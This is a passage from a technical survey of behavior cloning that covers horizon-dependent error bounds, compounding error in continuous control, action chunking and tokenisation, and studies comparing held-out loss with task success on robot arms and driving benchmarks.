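where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The horizon T doesn't appear. The older analysis, based on classification error, had an extra factor of T. When every step is worth up to 1, so that R equals T, the older bound requires a number of demonstrations that grows with T², while the new one requires a number that grows with T.

The proof counts an episode as wrong if the learner and expert disagree at any step. Until they first disagree, both pass through the same states, so the chance of a wrong episode is the same whether we follow the expert and check the learner's actions or follow the learner and check the expert's. An error measured on the expert's states therefore carries over to the learner's states without increasing.

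The T²ε theorem remains true, as does the fork example, where a learner that goes right with probability Tε loses T²ε. But the quadratic growth comes from holding ε fixed while T increases, and training doesn't hold ε fixed in this example. Each demonstration passes the fork once, regardless of its length, so training on n demonstrations reduces the probability of going right to roughly 1/n. The expected loss is then about T/n, and the average error per step, ε, is about 1/(nT), which falls as episodes get longer.

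Foster and colleagues show that classification error achieves the same rate as log loss if all the candidate policies are deterministic and the chosen one reproduces every demonstration exactly. The guarantee for log loss also covers stochastic experts.

The horizon can still affect the bound through the size of Π. If a policy has separate weights for every time step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to T, and the quadratic dependence returns. Earlier work had proved that offline imitation can't avoid this dependence in that case. The exception matters less in practice because most practical policies use one network for all steps.

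The theorem is no use for certifying a particular policy. With a million candidate policies, 200 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.70R. For a network with 10 million 16-bit weights, ln|Π| is about 111 million, and the bound rises to more than four million times R. The theorem describes how the need for data grows with the horizon. The held-out calculation above is a better way to learn about one trained policy.

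Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the horizon from 50 to 500 steps, scaling rewards so that the range of returns stayed the same. On a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the clone's shortfall hardly depended on the horizon, and in *BeamRider* it shrank slightly as episodes got longer. When a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the expert, which had to be a more complex network for longer sequences. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so these experiments test the theorem in conditions chosen to satisfy its main assumption.

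They also found that held-out log loss closely tracked reward during one training run on the walker, with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each. When they trained with squared error instead, a group of checkpoints had roughly the same held-out loss but different rewards. This is encouraging for log loss, though it is only one run on one task. The final policies trained with the two losses performed about equally well.

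### When the expert varies

Log loss is hard to interpret when people give the demonstrations, because they don't do exactly the same thing each time. When a demonstrator is equally likely to pass an obstacle on either side, even a perfect copy has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at that moment. A policy whose held-out loss totals 5 nats per episode is a perfect copy if the expert's entropy is also 5 nats, but if the expert is deterministic, the same loss guarantees only a 0.7% chance of matching a whole episode. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often the expert would have chosen differently in the same state, which is hard to estimate from demonstrations with camera images because they rarely contain the same state twice.

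The expert's entropy cancels when we compare the log losses of two policies. If one policy has a total log loss of 12 nats and another has 9, the second is 3 nats closer to the expert in KL divergence. The lower divergence reduces the limit on how much return the second policy can lose, but that policy may still do worse at the task than the first.

For continuous actions, the zero point of log loss is arbitrary because the loss uses probability densities, which depend on units. Expressing joint angles in radians instead of degrees leaves the policy unchanged but lowers the loss by ln 57.3, or about 4.05 nats, per joint. For six joints, that is about 24 nats per frame.

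Imitating a random expert also takes more data. Foster and colleagues show that the guarantee shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations rather than twice as many. How much this matters depends on the variance of the expert's choices, measured by their effect on the expected return. If the expert picks randomly between left and right and both work equally well, this variance is zero and the 1/n rate applies again, apart from a logarithmic factor. If some of the expert's random choices are mistakes, the slower rate applies. In the worst case, with rewards of up to 1 per step, the number of demonstrations again has to grow with T², and Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation algorithm can avoid this.

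### When the learner can't copy the expert

Foster's main results assume that some setting of the learner's weights reproduces the expert exactly. When none does, the policy class is misspecified, and more demonstrations can't bring the excess loss to zero. Suppose the demonstrator sometimes reacts to something the cameras don't show, and the best policy the learner can represent has an excess loss of 0.01 nats per step. The total is 1 nat over 100 steps and 5 nats over 500, at which point the Pinsker bound is too weak to rule out losing the whole return range.

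Foster and colleagues prove that dependence on the horizon returns for classification error when the class is misspecified in this way. For log loss, they recover a guarantee without T, but only by measuring misspecification over whole trajectories, and that measure can itself grow with T. Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study the problem theoretically for next-token prediction, the form of log-loss cloning used to train language models.

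Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, looked for the effect in simulated locomotion. Their experts saw the simulator's full state, while the clones saw only the last three observations. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps on three tasks, with a walker, a dog and a humanoid. Even after they scaled rewards by the horizon and adjusted for action-prediction error, the clones' shortfall grew strongly with the horizon.

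Song and colleagues contrast this with Foster's results on similar tasks, where the clone could represent its expert. They suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than having too few demonstrations. The comparison is imperfect because Song and colleagues trained on squared error, while Foster's main results are for log loss. But Foster's squared-error clones of the walker did about as well as the log-loss ones, so the choice of loss is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The engineer's arm resembles Song's setting more than Foster's, because the person who drove it was not a neural network and may have seen things that the two cameras missed.

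### Squared error and a system that drifts

For a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed size σ to each command, log loss is squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. If the expert had the same noise, and its intended command differed from the policy's by e, the excess log loss at that step would be e²/(2σ²), and the Pinsker bound would apply. If the expert has no noise, this argument fails. A policy that is off by a thousandth of a degree never outputs exactly the expert's command, so its classification error is 100%.

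Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, make this precise with a simple learning problem. A learner sees n exact samples of a function that doesn't change too steeply and has to predict its values elsewhere. It can get the average error down to about 1/n, but the expected classification error stays at 1 for any n. The bounds for discrete actions therefore don't cover a deterministic expert with continuous commands or, strictly speaking, Foster's own walker experiment.

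A system with one number as its state shows what can go wrong:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$$

Without control, any deviation of the state x from zero grows by 20% per step. The expert applies the control u = −1.2x, which returns the state to zero in one step. Every demonstration starts at x = 0 with no disturbances, so the recordings contain only x = 0 and u = 0.

The first learner always outputs u = 0.001. The second outputs u = −1.2x + 0.001. On every recorded frame both have an action error of exactly 0.001, but their rollouts are very different:

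| | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Action error on the demonstrations | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Distance from zero after 10 steps | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| After 25 steps | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| After 50 steps | 45 | 0.001 |

More demonstrations at x = 0 wouldn't distinguish the two learners. A lower error there wouldn't help the first learner much either, since reducing it tenfold only delays the same deviation by about 13 steps. Performance depends on how the learner responds when x is not zero, and the recordings have no such frames. A single frame at x = 0.1 would show the difference, because the expert's command there is −0.12, which makes the first learner's error 0.121, while the second's is still 0.001.

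Action error does bound performance when the learner keeps the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues define stability here to mean that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by at least a factor ρ per step, where ρ is below 1, apart from a constant C. If the system is stable in this sense with the learner in control, and the learner's command changes by at most K for each unit of change in the state, then

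$$\text{extra cost} \le \frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+K)\times\text{total action error}$$

for any cost that doesn't change too sharply with state or action. For the second learner K is 1.2, C is 1 and ρ can be as close to zero as one likes, so the factor is about 3.2. Its action error totals 0.05 over 50 steps, so the extra cost is at most about 0.16. The first learner doesn't keep the system stable, so the result doesn't apply to it. With nothing but the recordings, an evaluator can't tell which of the two learners she has.

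Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, try to train the missing response directly. Besides the usual squared error, they penalise the difference between how the policy's output should change from one recorded state to the next and how the expert's action did change. They report better performance on standard control benchmarks, especially with little data. But the extra term constrains the policy's response only in directions in which the recorded states move. In the example above the state never moves, so the term would be zero for both learners.

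### Stable systems can fail too

It would be natural to blame the factor of 1.2 and expect cloning to be safe on systems that settle down by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this isn't so. They consider systems that are stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, with an expert whose commands are deterministic and vary smoothly with the state. They construct a family of such problems in which a learner with n demonstrations can reach an action error of order εₙ on the expert's states, but for any algorithm that returns a simple policy there is a problem in the family where the cost of acting is at least

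$$C_2\,\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(MK^2)\}$$

C₂ doesn't depend on T or n, and M limits how sharply the policy can bend. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 after 50 steps and 132 after 100, so the error grows exponentially until it reaches the ceiling. "Simple" means that the policy's average command varies smoothly with the current state, and that any noise it adds is the same in every state. The result applies to every method that trains such a policy from recordings alone, including offline reinforcement learning with a known reward.

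A learner can make a stable system unstable. Suppose one system is x' = 0.9x + u, with an expert that applies u = −0.8x, and another is x' = 0.9x − u, with an expert that applies u = +0.8x. Each expert shrinks any deviation to a tenth of its size in one step. If the experts are swapped, both systems become x' = 1.7x and diverge. A learner that can't tell which system it is controlling could keep either one stable by applying u = 0. Simchowitz and colleagues use a two-dimensional version in which the demonstrations don't identify the true system and doing nothing would imitate the expert poorly.

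In their simulation of such a system, a policy cloned with squared error drifted further and further away. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its commands in blocks of four or eight improved it further. Random commands and no commands at all gave larger errors at first, but these errors didn't build up, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. The system was built to be hard, so these results don't predict how often cloning fails on real robots.

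The theorem has several exceptions. It doesn't apply if the learner knows the dynamics, since the learner can then restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. It also doesn't apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning then has limited compounding error, even if the system would be unstable without the expert. The single frame at x = 0.1 is a specific case of this result, which gives the engineer a reason to record demonstrations that start slightly off course.

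More complex policies can also avoid the lower bound, for example by changing abruptly between nearby states, by using randomness that depends on the state, as diffusion policies do, or by committing to several actions at once. Diffusion policies help even when the expert has only one way of doing the task. However, if the system itself can be unstable and the learner has only ordinary recordings, no kind of policy avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

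### Executing actions in blocks

Action chunking means executing a block of actions between observations, as ACT does. Within a block, the commands don't respond to new deviations. On a stable system these deviations die away, whereas a policy that reacted at every step might amplify them. Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that chunking can limit compounding error under certain stability conditions. On an unstable system like x' = 1.2x + u, chunking lets deviations grow between observations.

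The more common explanation is that chunking helps by shortening the horizon. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so its horizon is no shorter. On average across the tasks, delayed policies did at least as well as chunking.

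Lazzati and colleagues find that chunking reduces compounding error, but that acting on older observations usually achieves the same reduction. Fewer decisions therefore can't be the main reason chunking works on these tasks, and putting a smaller T into the T²ε theorem doesn't explain it. They identify two other causes. First, human actions were easiest to predict from an observation ten steps earlier, which suggests that people respond with a delay. Second, a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays, so it behaves somewhat like an average of several models. When they ran a chunked policy as a set of policies with randomly chosen delays, it matched ordinary chunking in every setting they tried, including on real robots.

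### Turning commands into tokens

Some robot policies avoid squared error by rounding each continuous command to one of a fixed set of values, called tokens, and training with log loss as a language model does. With 256 equal bins over a joint's 180-degree range, rounding moves a command by at most 0.35 degrees. Using tokens makes log-loss bounds possible again, but collecting more demonstrations does not remove the rounding error.

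Cao and Xie prove that the two errors add. For an expert whose tokens vary at random, the gap in return is at most of the order of

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + T^2\varepsilon_q$$

where ε_q is the average rounding error and each step is worth up to 1. The second term grows with the square of the horizon, but not exponentially. They assume that deviations from the expert's path die away, that the expert's tokenised policy is among the candidates, and that every candidate gives similar probabilities to each token in similar states. They also prove that some problems cost at least of the order of T times the rounding error, whatever the algorithm.

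The rounding method matters as much as its average error. Equal bins limit the error for every command. A learned tokeniser, fitted to the recorded commands, may have a small average error on the demonstrations but assign very different tokens to two nearly identical commands. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth, deterministic expert where such a tokeniser has an average error of order ε_q, yet acting on the rounded commands loses a fixed share of the maximum return. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because even the expert's commands fail once rounded.

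One way to remove a factor of T from the rounding term is to also train a model of how the system responds. The learner runs its policy inside that model and sends the resulting commands to the real system without adjusting them to what happens there. The real system's stability then limits the effect of the rounding errors, much as it does with chunking. The guarantee requires the learner's class of models to include the true dynamics. Cao and Xie say that learning a model for a whole episode may be hard and suggest using one over shorter stretches.

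Cao and Xie also bound the return gap for policies trained on action error, without using tokens. If the system is stable under the expert and the learner's action probabilities change gradually with the state, the gap is at most on the order of T times the total action error. A deterministic policy meets the second condition only if its action is the same in every state, so the learner has to add noise. This noise adds to the action error, but reducing the noise weakens the guarantee.

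The expert's entropy is still unknown when actions are represented as tokens. When a person's commands vary smoothly, halving the width of fine bins spreads the same variation over twice as many tokens, which adds about 0.69 nats per joint to the log loss of every frame. For six joints and 535 frames, that is over 2,200 nats per demonstration, even for a perfect copy of the expert. The engineer therefore can't compare the log losses of two policies that use different bins.

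## Comparing held-out error with task success on robots and in driving

According to the theorems, a policy with a low held-out loss can succeed almost always or almost never. Only experiments can show how often the loss is a poor guide to success in practice. Several of the early results come from simulators because success rates are easy to measure there.

### Early results in simulation

Mandlekar and colleagues ran every checkpoint in simulation for the 2021 robomimic study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 50 to 100% worse than the best one, where 100% worse means it never succeeded. The designers of ACT instead ran whichever checkpoint had the lowest validation loss. *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024), a Hugging Face community article, quotes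 both and reports tests on two simulated tasks. In PushT, a diffusion policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In Transfer Cube, an ACT policy passes a cube from one robot arm to another. The figures are averages over three training runs, with 500 rollouts per evaluation.

| Task | Training steps | Held-out loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 20,000 | 0.041 | 40% |
| PushT | 50,000 | 0.097 | 63% |
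| PushT | 90,000 | 0.056 | 51% |
| Transfer Cube | 30,000 | 0.229 | 53% |
| Transfer Cube | 70,000 | 0.224 | 60% |
| Transfer Cube | 100,000 | 0.224 | 62% |

According to the article, loss and success are uncorrelated. On PushT, however, lower loss goes with lower success across the three checkpoints, so choosing the one with the lowest loss would give 40% success instead of 63%. The same rule would work reasonably well on Transfer Cube, where loss is lowest, by a small margin, at 70,000 steps and success there is only two percentage points below the best. But the loss changes by just 2% while success rises by nine percentage points, so someone relying on it could easily stop training too early.

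Squared error in the actions did not predict success any better on PushT. The error rose by 3% between 40,000 and 60,000 steps, while success rose from 61% to 63%. At a later checkpoint the error was about the same, but success had dropped to 50%. Three checkpoints per comparison is weak evidence, and the article uses them to confirm a pattern already visible in smaller tests.

Success can also vary sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of data. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) observed that these adjustments hardly changed the cloning loss but made the reward over long episodes swing sharply. They attribute the swings to feedback, in which each adjustment slightly changes the policy's commands and an unstable system amplifies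 the change, as in the earlier example where deviations grew by 20% per step.

Many standard remedies didn't help, but an exponential moving average (EMA) did. This means keeping a running average of the weights during training and deploying the averaged weights. Block and colleagues found the same instability, and the same benefit from averaging, in language models.

### 930 rollouts on a real arm

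Cowling compared held-out error with task success on hardware, using the arm that has to find a green ball between two red ones. The study covers 82 checkpoints and 930 rollouts across four policies. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction along with the camera images. Their developers had already trained them on demonstrations from other robots.

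Cowling trained each policy on nested sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with several training runs per set that differed only in their random seed. Diffusion Policy comes in two versions. One learned from the original recordings, and the other from trimmed recordings without the idle seconds before the operator first moved. Each test block ran a checkpoint once from each of ten fixed ball placements, with a limit of 30 seconds per rollout. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, a companion paper on the same models, gives these success rates, each from 20 to 50 rollouts:

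| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion, trimmed | Diffusion, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 28% | 70% | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| 50 | 45% | 68% | 53% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| 200 | 88% | 73% | 38% | 40% | 10% |

These results come from one task on one arm, in preprints by a single author. The operator who scored the rollouts knew which policy was running, though a later check against the recordings changed only 27 of 1,340 labels. The rollouts also took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. The results are a detailed case study, and another task could easily produce a different ranking of the policies.

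Within each policy, lower action error on the 25 held-out demonstrations went with higher success. From the first column of correlations below alone, the engineer might conclude that this error predicts success, at least for ACT.

| Policy | Correlation of action error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
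| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion, original | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

More demonstrations lower the action error and, up to a point, raise the success rate, so the two would correlate even if the error contained no other information about the policy. To check this, Cowling simulated the rollouts 5,000 times, giving every checkpoint the average success rate of all checkpoints of its kind trained on the same number of demonstrations. The simulated correlations, in the middle column, are about as strong as the real ones. For every policy, action error correlates with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations at −0.95 or stronger, so it is nearly a measure of how much data the policy had.

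If all the engineer's candidate policies learned from the same 200 demonstrations, only the last column matters to her, and none of its values differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

That column is only weak evidence that held-out error and success on the arm are uncorrelated, however. Testing the same checkpoint twice changed its score by 2 successes out of 10 on average, which is enough noise to hide a modest correlation. There may also have been little real difference in success between ACT's seeds to predict, since their scores on the arm varied no more than chance would produce. The scores of SmolVLA's seeds did vary by more than chance, but their held-out errors were within about 1% of each other.

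π0.5 shows another limit. With 25 demonstrations it succeeded in 28 of 40 rollouts, and with 200 in 29 of 40, although its held-out error kept falling. The companion paper places the remaining failures mostly in the grasp. From 25 demonstrations upward, π0.5 got its gripper around the ball in 37 or 38 of every 40 rollouts, but it carried the ball in only 28 to 31 of them. A grasp takes up few frames, so an average over the whole demonstration can improve a lot without the grasp getting any better.

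Error on the training demonstrations is even less useful for comparing policies trained on different amounts of data. A policy trained on 12 demonstrations fits those 12 almost perfectly but does badly on the arm. When Cowling measured every policy's loss on the 12 demonstrations they had all been trained on, higher loss correlated with higher success (+0.86 for ACT).

### The lowest error and 3 successes in 110

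Ranking the policies by held-out error almost exactly reversed their ranking by task success. Cowling ranked the four policies, counting the two versions of Diffusion Policy separately, by action error and by success after training on 200 demonstrations. The correlation between error and success was +0.90, meaning that policies with higher error tended to succeed more often. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest held-out error in the study, but it succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of training data.

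Some of this reversal comes from how the policies were scored. The action error covers 24 steps for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 100 for ACT. ACT has to predict the longest stretch, which puts it at a disadvantage on the recordings regardless of how well it works on the arm. The ranking also has only five entries, so chance alone would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, about one time in twelve.

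SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both execute 50 steps at a time. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly the same, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. SmolVLA did worse mainly because its arm often stayed still.

### The arm that never starts

Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings stayed in the rest pose in 106 of 110 rollouts, and SmolVLA did so in 94 of 200. ACT and π0.5 always left it. The commands stayed within a few degrees of the starting position, so the motors weren't at fault.

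The likely cause is the pause at the start of each demonstration, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. At 30 frames per second, that is about 84 frames in which the arm is at rest and the recorded command is to stay there. A policy that copies these frames keeps the arm still, so its next image again shows an arm at rest. The operator eventually moved for a reason that no camera captured, such as having finished getting ready. The images therefore contain no cue for the policy to start, and the arm can stay still for the full 30 seconds.

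A held-out set of demonstrations can't reveal this fault, because the operator moved the arm in every one. A policy that stays still scores well on the idle frames, and it may also copy the later frames very well, since the operator has already got the arm moving in them. To expose the fault, an evaluator would need images of the resting arm labeled with the first movement, but the recordings mostly pair such images with stillness. Cowling suggests checking whether the commands a policy outputs from the opening frames would move the arm within a second, but has not yet tested how well this predicts whether the arm will start moving.

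Driving researchers call a similar fault the inertia problem. Cowling traces it to Codevilla (2019), *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, which studies how biased datasets and other problems limit cloned driving policies. In recorded traffic, a stopped car usually stays stopped in the next frame, so a policy can learn that being stopped is a reason to stay stopped. This is close to the copycat problem, but it doesn't require a history of past frames, because a single observation is enough to show that the car or the arm is at rest.

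Trimming the idle start from the training recordings made a large difference. In four matched comparisons, with the same seeds and numbers of demonstrations, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, or from 5% to 49%. Over all the rollouts, the share in which the arm started rose from 4% to 90%. An engineer who looked only at held-out error would have missed this improvement, because the trimmed policies scored slightly worse. (The trimmed hold-out set lacks the idle frames, which are easy to predict, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.)

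The companion paper checked whether the arm itself had changed between the two rounds of tests. A policy retrained on the original recordings and tested alongside those trained on the trimmed recordings failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts. This supports the explanation, but other results complicate it. Two more Diffusion Policy models, retrained on the original recordings with weight averaging, started in 12 of 20 rollouts, while their counterparts without it started in 2 of 20, even though their held-out errors were almost identical. Two models are too few to credit the averaging for this gap, and it made no measurable difference for π0.5 or for the Diffusion Policy trained on the trimmed recordings. This was also a weak test of Block's remedy, because the learning rate in these runs shrank to a small fraction of its starting value, so the final weights were already close to their average.

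Lighting also affected whether the arm started. Cowling ran five checkpoints of Diffusion Policy, trained on the original recordings, 50 times in dim light and 50 times in brighter light closer to that of the demonstrations. The arm started twice in dim light and 16 times in bright light. SmolVLA changed much less, from 32 starts to 36. Error on held-out demonstrations can't reveal this effect either, because they were recorded in the original light.

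It's still unclear why only two of the four policies, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, froze. Cowling suggests the reason is how far ahead each policy predicts. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 steps, so for roughly the first 36 frames of a typical demonstration, it is trained to predict only stillness. ACT predicts 100 steps, which usually include the start of the movement. SmolVLA, which predicts 50 steps, also fits this explanation. But π0.5 predicts 50 steps too, learned from the same recordings, and never froze.

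SmolVLA's held-out action error was much more useful for predicting success once the arm had started. The error was only weakly correlated with how often the arm started (−0.18), but its correlation with success among the rollouts in which the arm started was −0.81. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the rollouts in which it started, close to π0.5's 73%, as their nearly equal errors would suggest.

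The −0.81 should be read with the same caution as the other correlations. SmolVLA's success among started rollouts rose from 11% with 12 demonstrations to 71% with 200, so the amount of data may again explain much of the correlation. Some checkpoints also started only two or three times. Still, measuring how often the arm starts separately from how often it succeeds once started takes little effort and is informative. If the engineer's arm succeeds in 38% of its rollouts, she can look at the ones where it never moved to find out whether she needs to trim her recordings or improve the grasp.

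### Why a diffusion policy's loss rises while its actions improve

Cowling also scored 700 intermediate checkpoints on the held-out demonstrations. For ACT, loss and action error both dropped slightly early on and then plateaued. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint for every amount of data, then climbed to between two and five times that value. Meanwhile, action error stayed roughly level for policies trained on few demonstrations and fell for those trained on many, by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA.

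For both policies, the loss measures how well the network recovers recorded actions from noisy copies. SmolVLA uses flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. According to Cowling, a network that trains for a long time on a fixed set of demonstrations learns to pull any noisy action strongly towards one it has seen. The correct action for a held-out frame is not among those, so the network pulls the noisy action strongly towards a slightly wrong one.

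To illustrate how large the penalty can be with invented numbers, suppose a joint moved to 11 degrees in the held-out demonstration and to 10 degrees in the most similar training demonstration. The program adds noise with a typical size of 0.5 degrees to the 11. A network that has memorised the 10 treats the extra degree as noise, so its noise estimate is off by 1/0.5 = 2 units, a squared error of 4. A network that had learned nothing and always guessed zero noise would have an average squared error of 1.

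On the robot, the policy starts from pure noise rather than a corrupted copy of the correct action, and it outputs 10 degrees, only one degree off. An early checkpoint might have a loss near 1 at this noise level and output an action several degrees off. Memorisation raises the loss most at low noise levels, where a small difference between two good actions is large compared with the noise.

If Cowling had stopped training at the lowest held-out loss, every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run would have ended at 10% of its planned length. Action error at that point was up to 41% higher than at the end. In the PushT experiment, the diffusion policy's loss more than doubled while its success rate rose from 40% to 63%.

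It is less certain that action error can safely replace measuring task success within a single training run. Cowling recommends using it to decide when to stop training, but ran only final checkpoints on the arm, so we don't know whether success followed the error during training there. In PushT, success did not follow the error during training.

### Steering error and crashes

Engineers building self-driving cars had run into the same problem years earlier. They call a score open-loop if it comes from recorded observations, without the policy acting, and closed-loop if the policy's actions determine what it observes next.

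Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested each at several points during training. The networks varied in architecture, training data and loss function. The expert was a program that knew the exact positions of all the cars, and it also supplied the throttle and brake. The table shows how strongly each open-loop score correlated with the share of trips the network completed in a town it had not trained in.

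| Open-loop score | Strength of correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| The same, with disturbances in the recorded driving | 0.54 |
| The same, with two side cameras added | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Errors in choosing left, straight or right, forward camera | 0.65 |

For each open-loop score, the correlation covers only the half of the networks that scored better. Excluding the rest tends to lower the correlation, but it better reflects the choice an engineer faces, since engineers would discard the obviously bad networks anyway.

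The choice of recordings mattered more than the choice of formula. A camera that points 30 degrees to the side captures roughly what the forward camera would record if the car had turned off course. Disturbances push the car off its usual path, so the recordings include recoveries. Both add states that an undisturbed expert seldom reaches, as the single frame at x = 0.1 does in the example of the unstable system.

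Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. Their steering looked equally good over most of the recording. The network that crashed made a large mistake in a turn, but a mistake that brief hardly affects the average error.

Codevilla and colleagues also simulated an engineer tuning one setting at a time, in 12 comparisons. The model with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of them. The model with the fewest frames where the steering was off by more than a tenth of the expert's steering angle drove best in 10. These counts come from single evaluations of 25 trips each, so a few of the models that drove best may have been lucky.

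### Scoring the plan instead of the copy

In the 2010s, much of this work relied on simulated towns. The nuPlan benchmark instead uses real recorded traffic. Its open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's, and its closed-loop score measures collisions, progress and similar outcomes in simulation. Dauner and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that the two scores were badly misaligned. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned planners in closed loop. A hybrid of a rule-based and a learned planner beat 24 other entries to win the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

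*Towards learning-based planning*, the nuPlan benchmark paper (Karnchanachari et al., 2024), points out a weakness in this comparison. The rules that won the paper's own closed-loop tests, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), are similar to those that control the other cars in the simulator, which may have given the old planner an unfair advantage. A closed-loop simulator is only a proxy for the road, and it can favour planners that share its assumptions.

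Distance from the human driver's path is also easy to exploit. Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes, another widely used driving dataset. In most recorded driving, the car's motion changes little from one moment to the next, so a planner can score well without any view of the road.

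*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a way of scoring a plan by its consequences. The planner sees one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. A program then moves the car along that plan on a map of the scene, while the other cars follow their recorded paths. The PDM score combines the results:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car avoids coming too close to a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92. A plan that hits a pedestrian scores zero even if it closely follows the human driver's path. Passing an obstacle on a different side than the human driver did does not lower the score.

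The PDM score is still an open-loop score. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies it that way because the planner acts only once and receives no feedback. In the original tests, the PDM score consistently correlated better with closed-loop driving than nuPlan's open-loop score did. The correlation was stronger when the closed-loop test lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as expected if small deviations need time to add up.

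The engineer can't easily use this method for her robot arm. Replaying the recorded scene works tolerably in traffic because the other cars would mostly have moved the same way whatever the tested policy did. The ball on her table moves only when the gripper moves it, so a recording can't show what would have happened under a different plan.

### Testing a planner a little off course

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, extended this method to test recovery from mistakes. Before any planner is involved, their program reconstructs each recorded scene in three dimensions and renders new camera images from nearby positions, up to two metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds. The planner first plans from the real images, which gives a score s₁ and an endpoint x̂. It then plans again from each of the rendered positions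 xᵢ, and positions near its own endpoint count for more:

$$s = s_1\sum_i \hat w_i\, s_2^i, \qquad \hat w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-\hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here s₂ⁱ is the score of the plan made from position xᵢ, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. If a planner tends to drift left, most of its second score comes from scenes in which the car is already too far left. The second score therefore estimates how the planner behaves in states it would reach itself, without running a simulator in a loop or asking an expert.

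Cao and colleagues compared this score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned. The Pearson correlation was 0.89. Scoring only the first plan gave 0.83, and distance from the human driver's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. Each scene requires about 13 runs of the planner instead of 80, but reconstructing it beforehand takes one to two hours.

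The gain from 0.83 to 0.89 is real but modest, so most of the improvement over path distance comes from scoring a plan's consequences instead of its similarity to the expert's path. Some of the planners are very crude and just hold a constant speed or turn rate, and including such poor candidates tends to raise a correlation. All 83 planners received the true positions of the surrounding cars instead of camera images, so the rendered images played no part in the 0.89 correlation and remain untested by it.

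In a separate experiment, an image-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images of the same views, so rendering lowered the score only slightly. The planner scored 44.2 on rendered images from the displaced positions, and most of that drop must come from its difficulty with being off course. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much covariate shift degrades a cloned driving policy.

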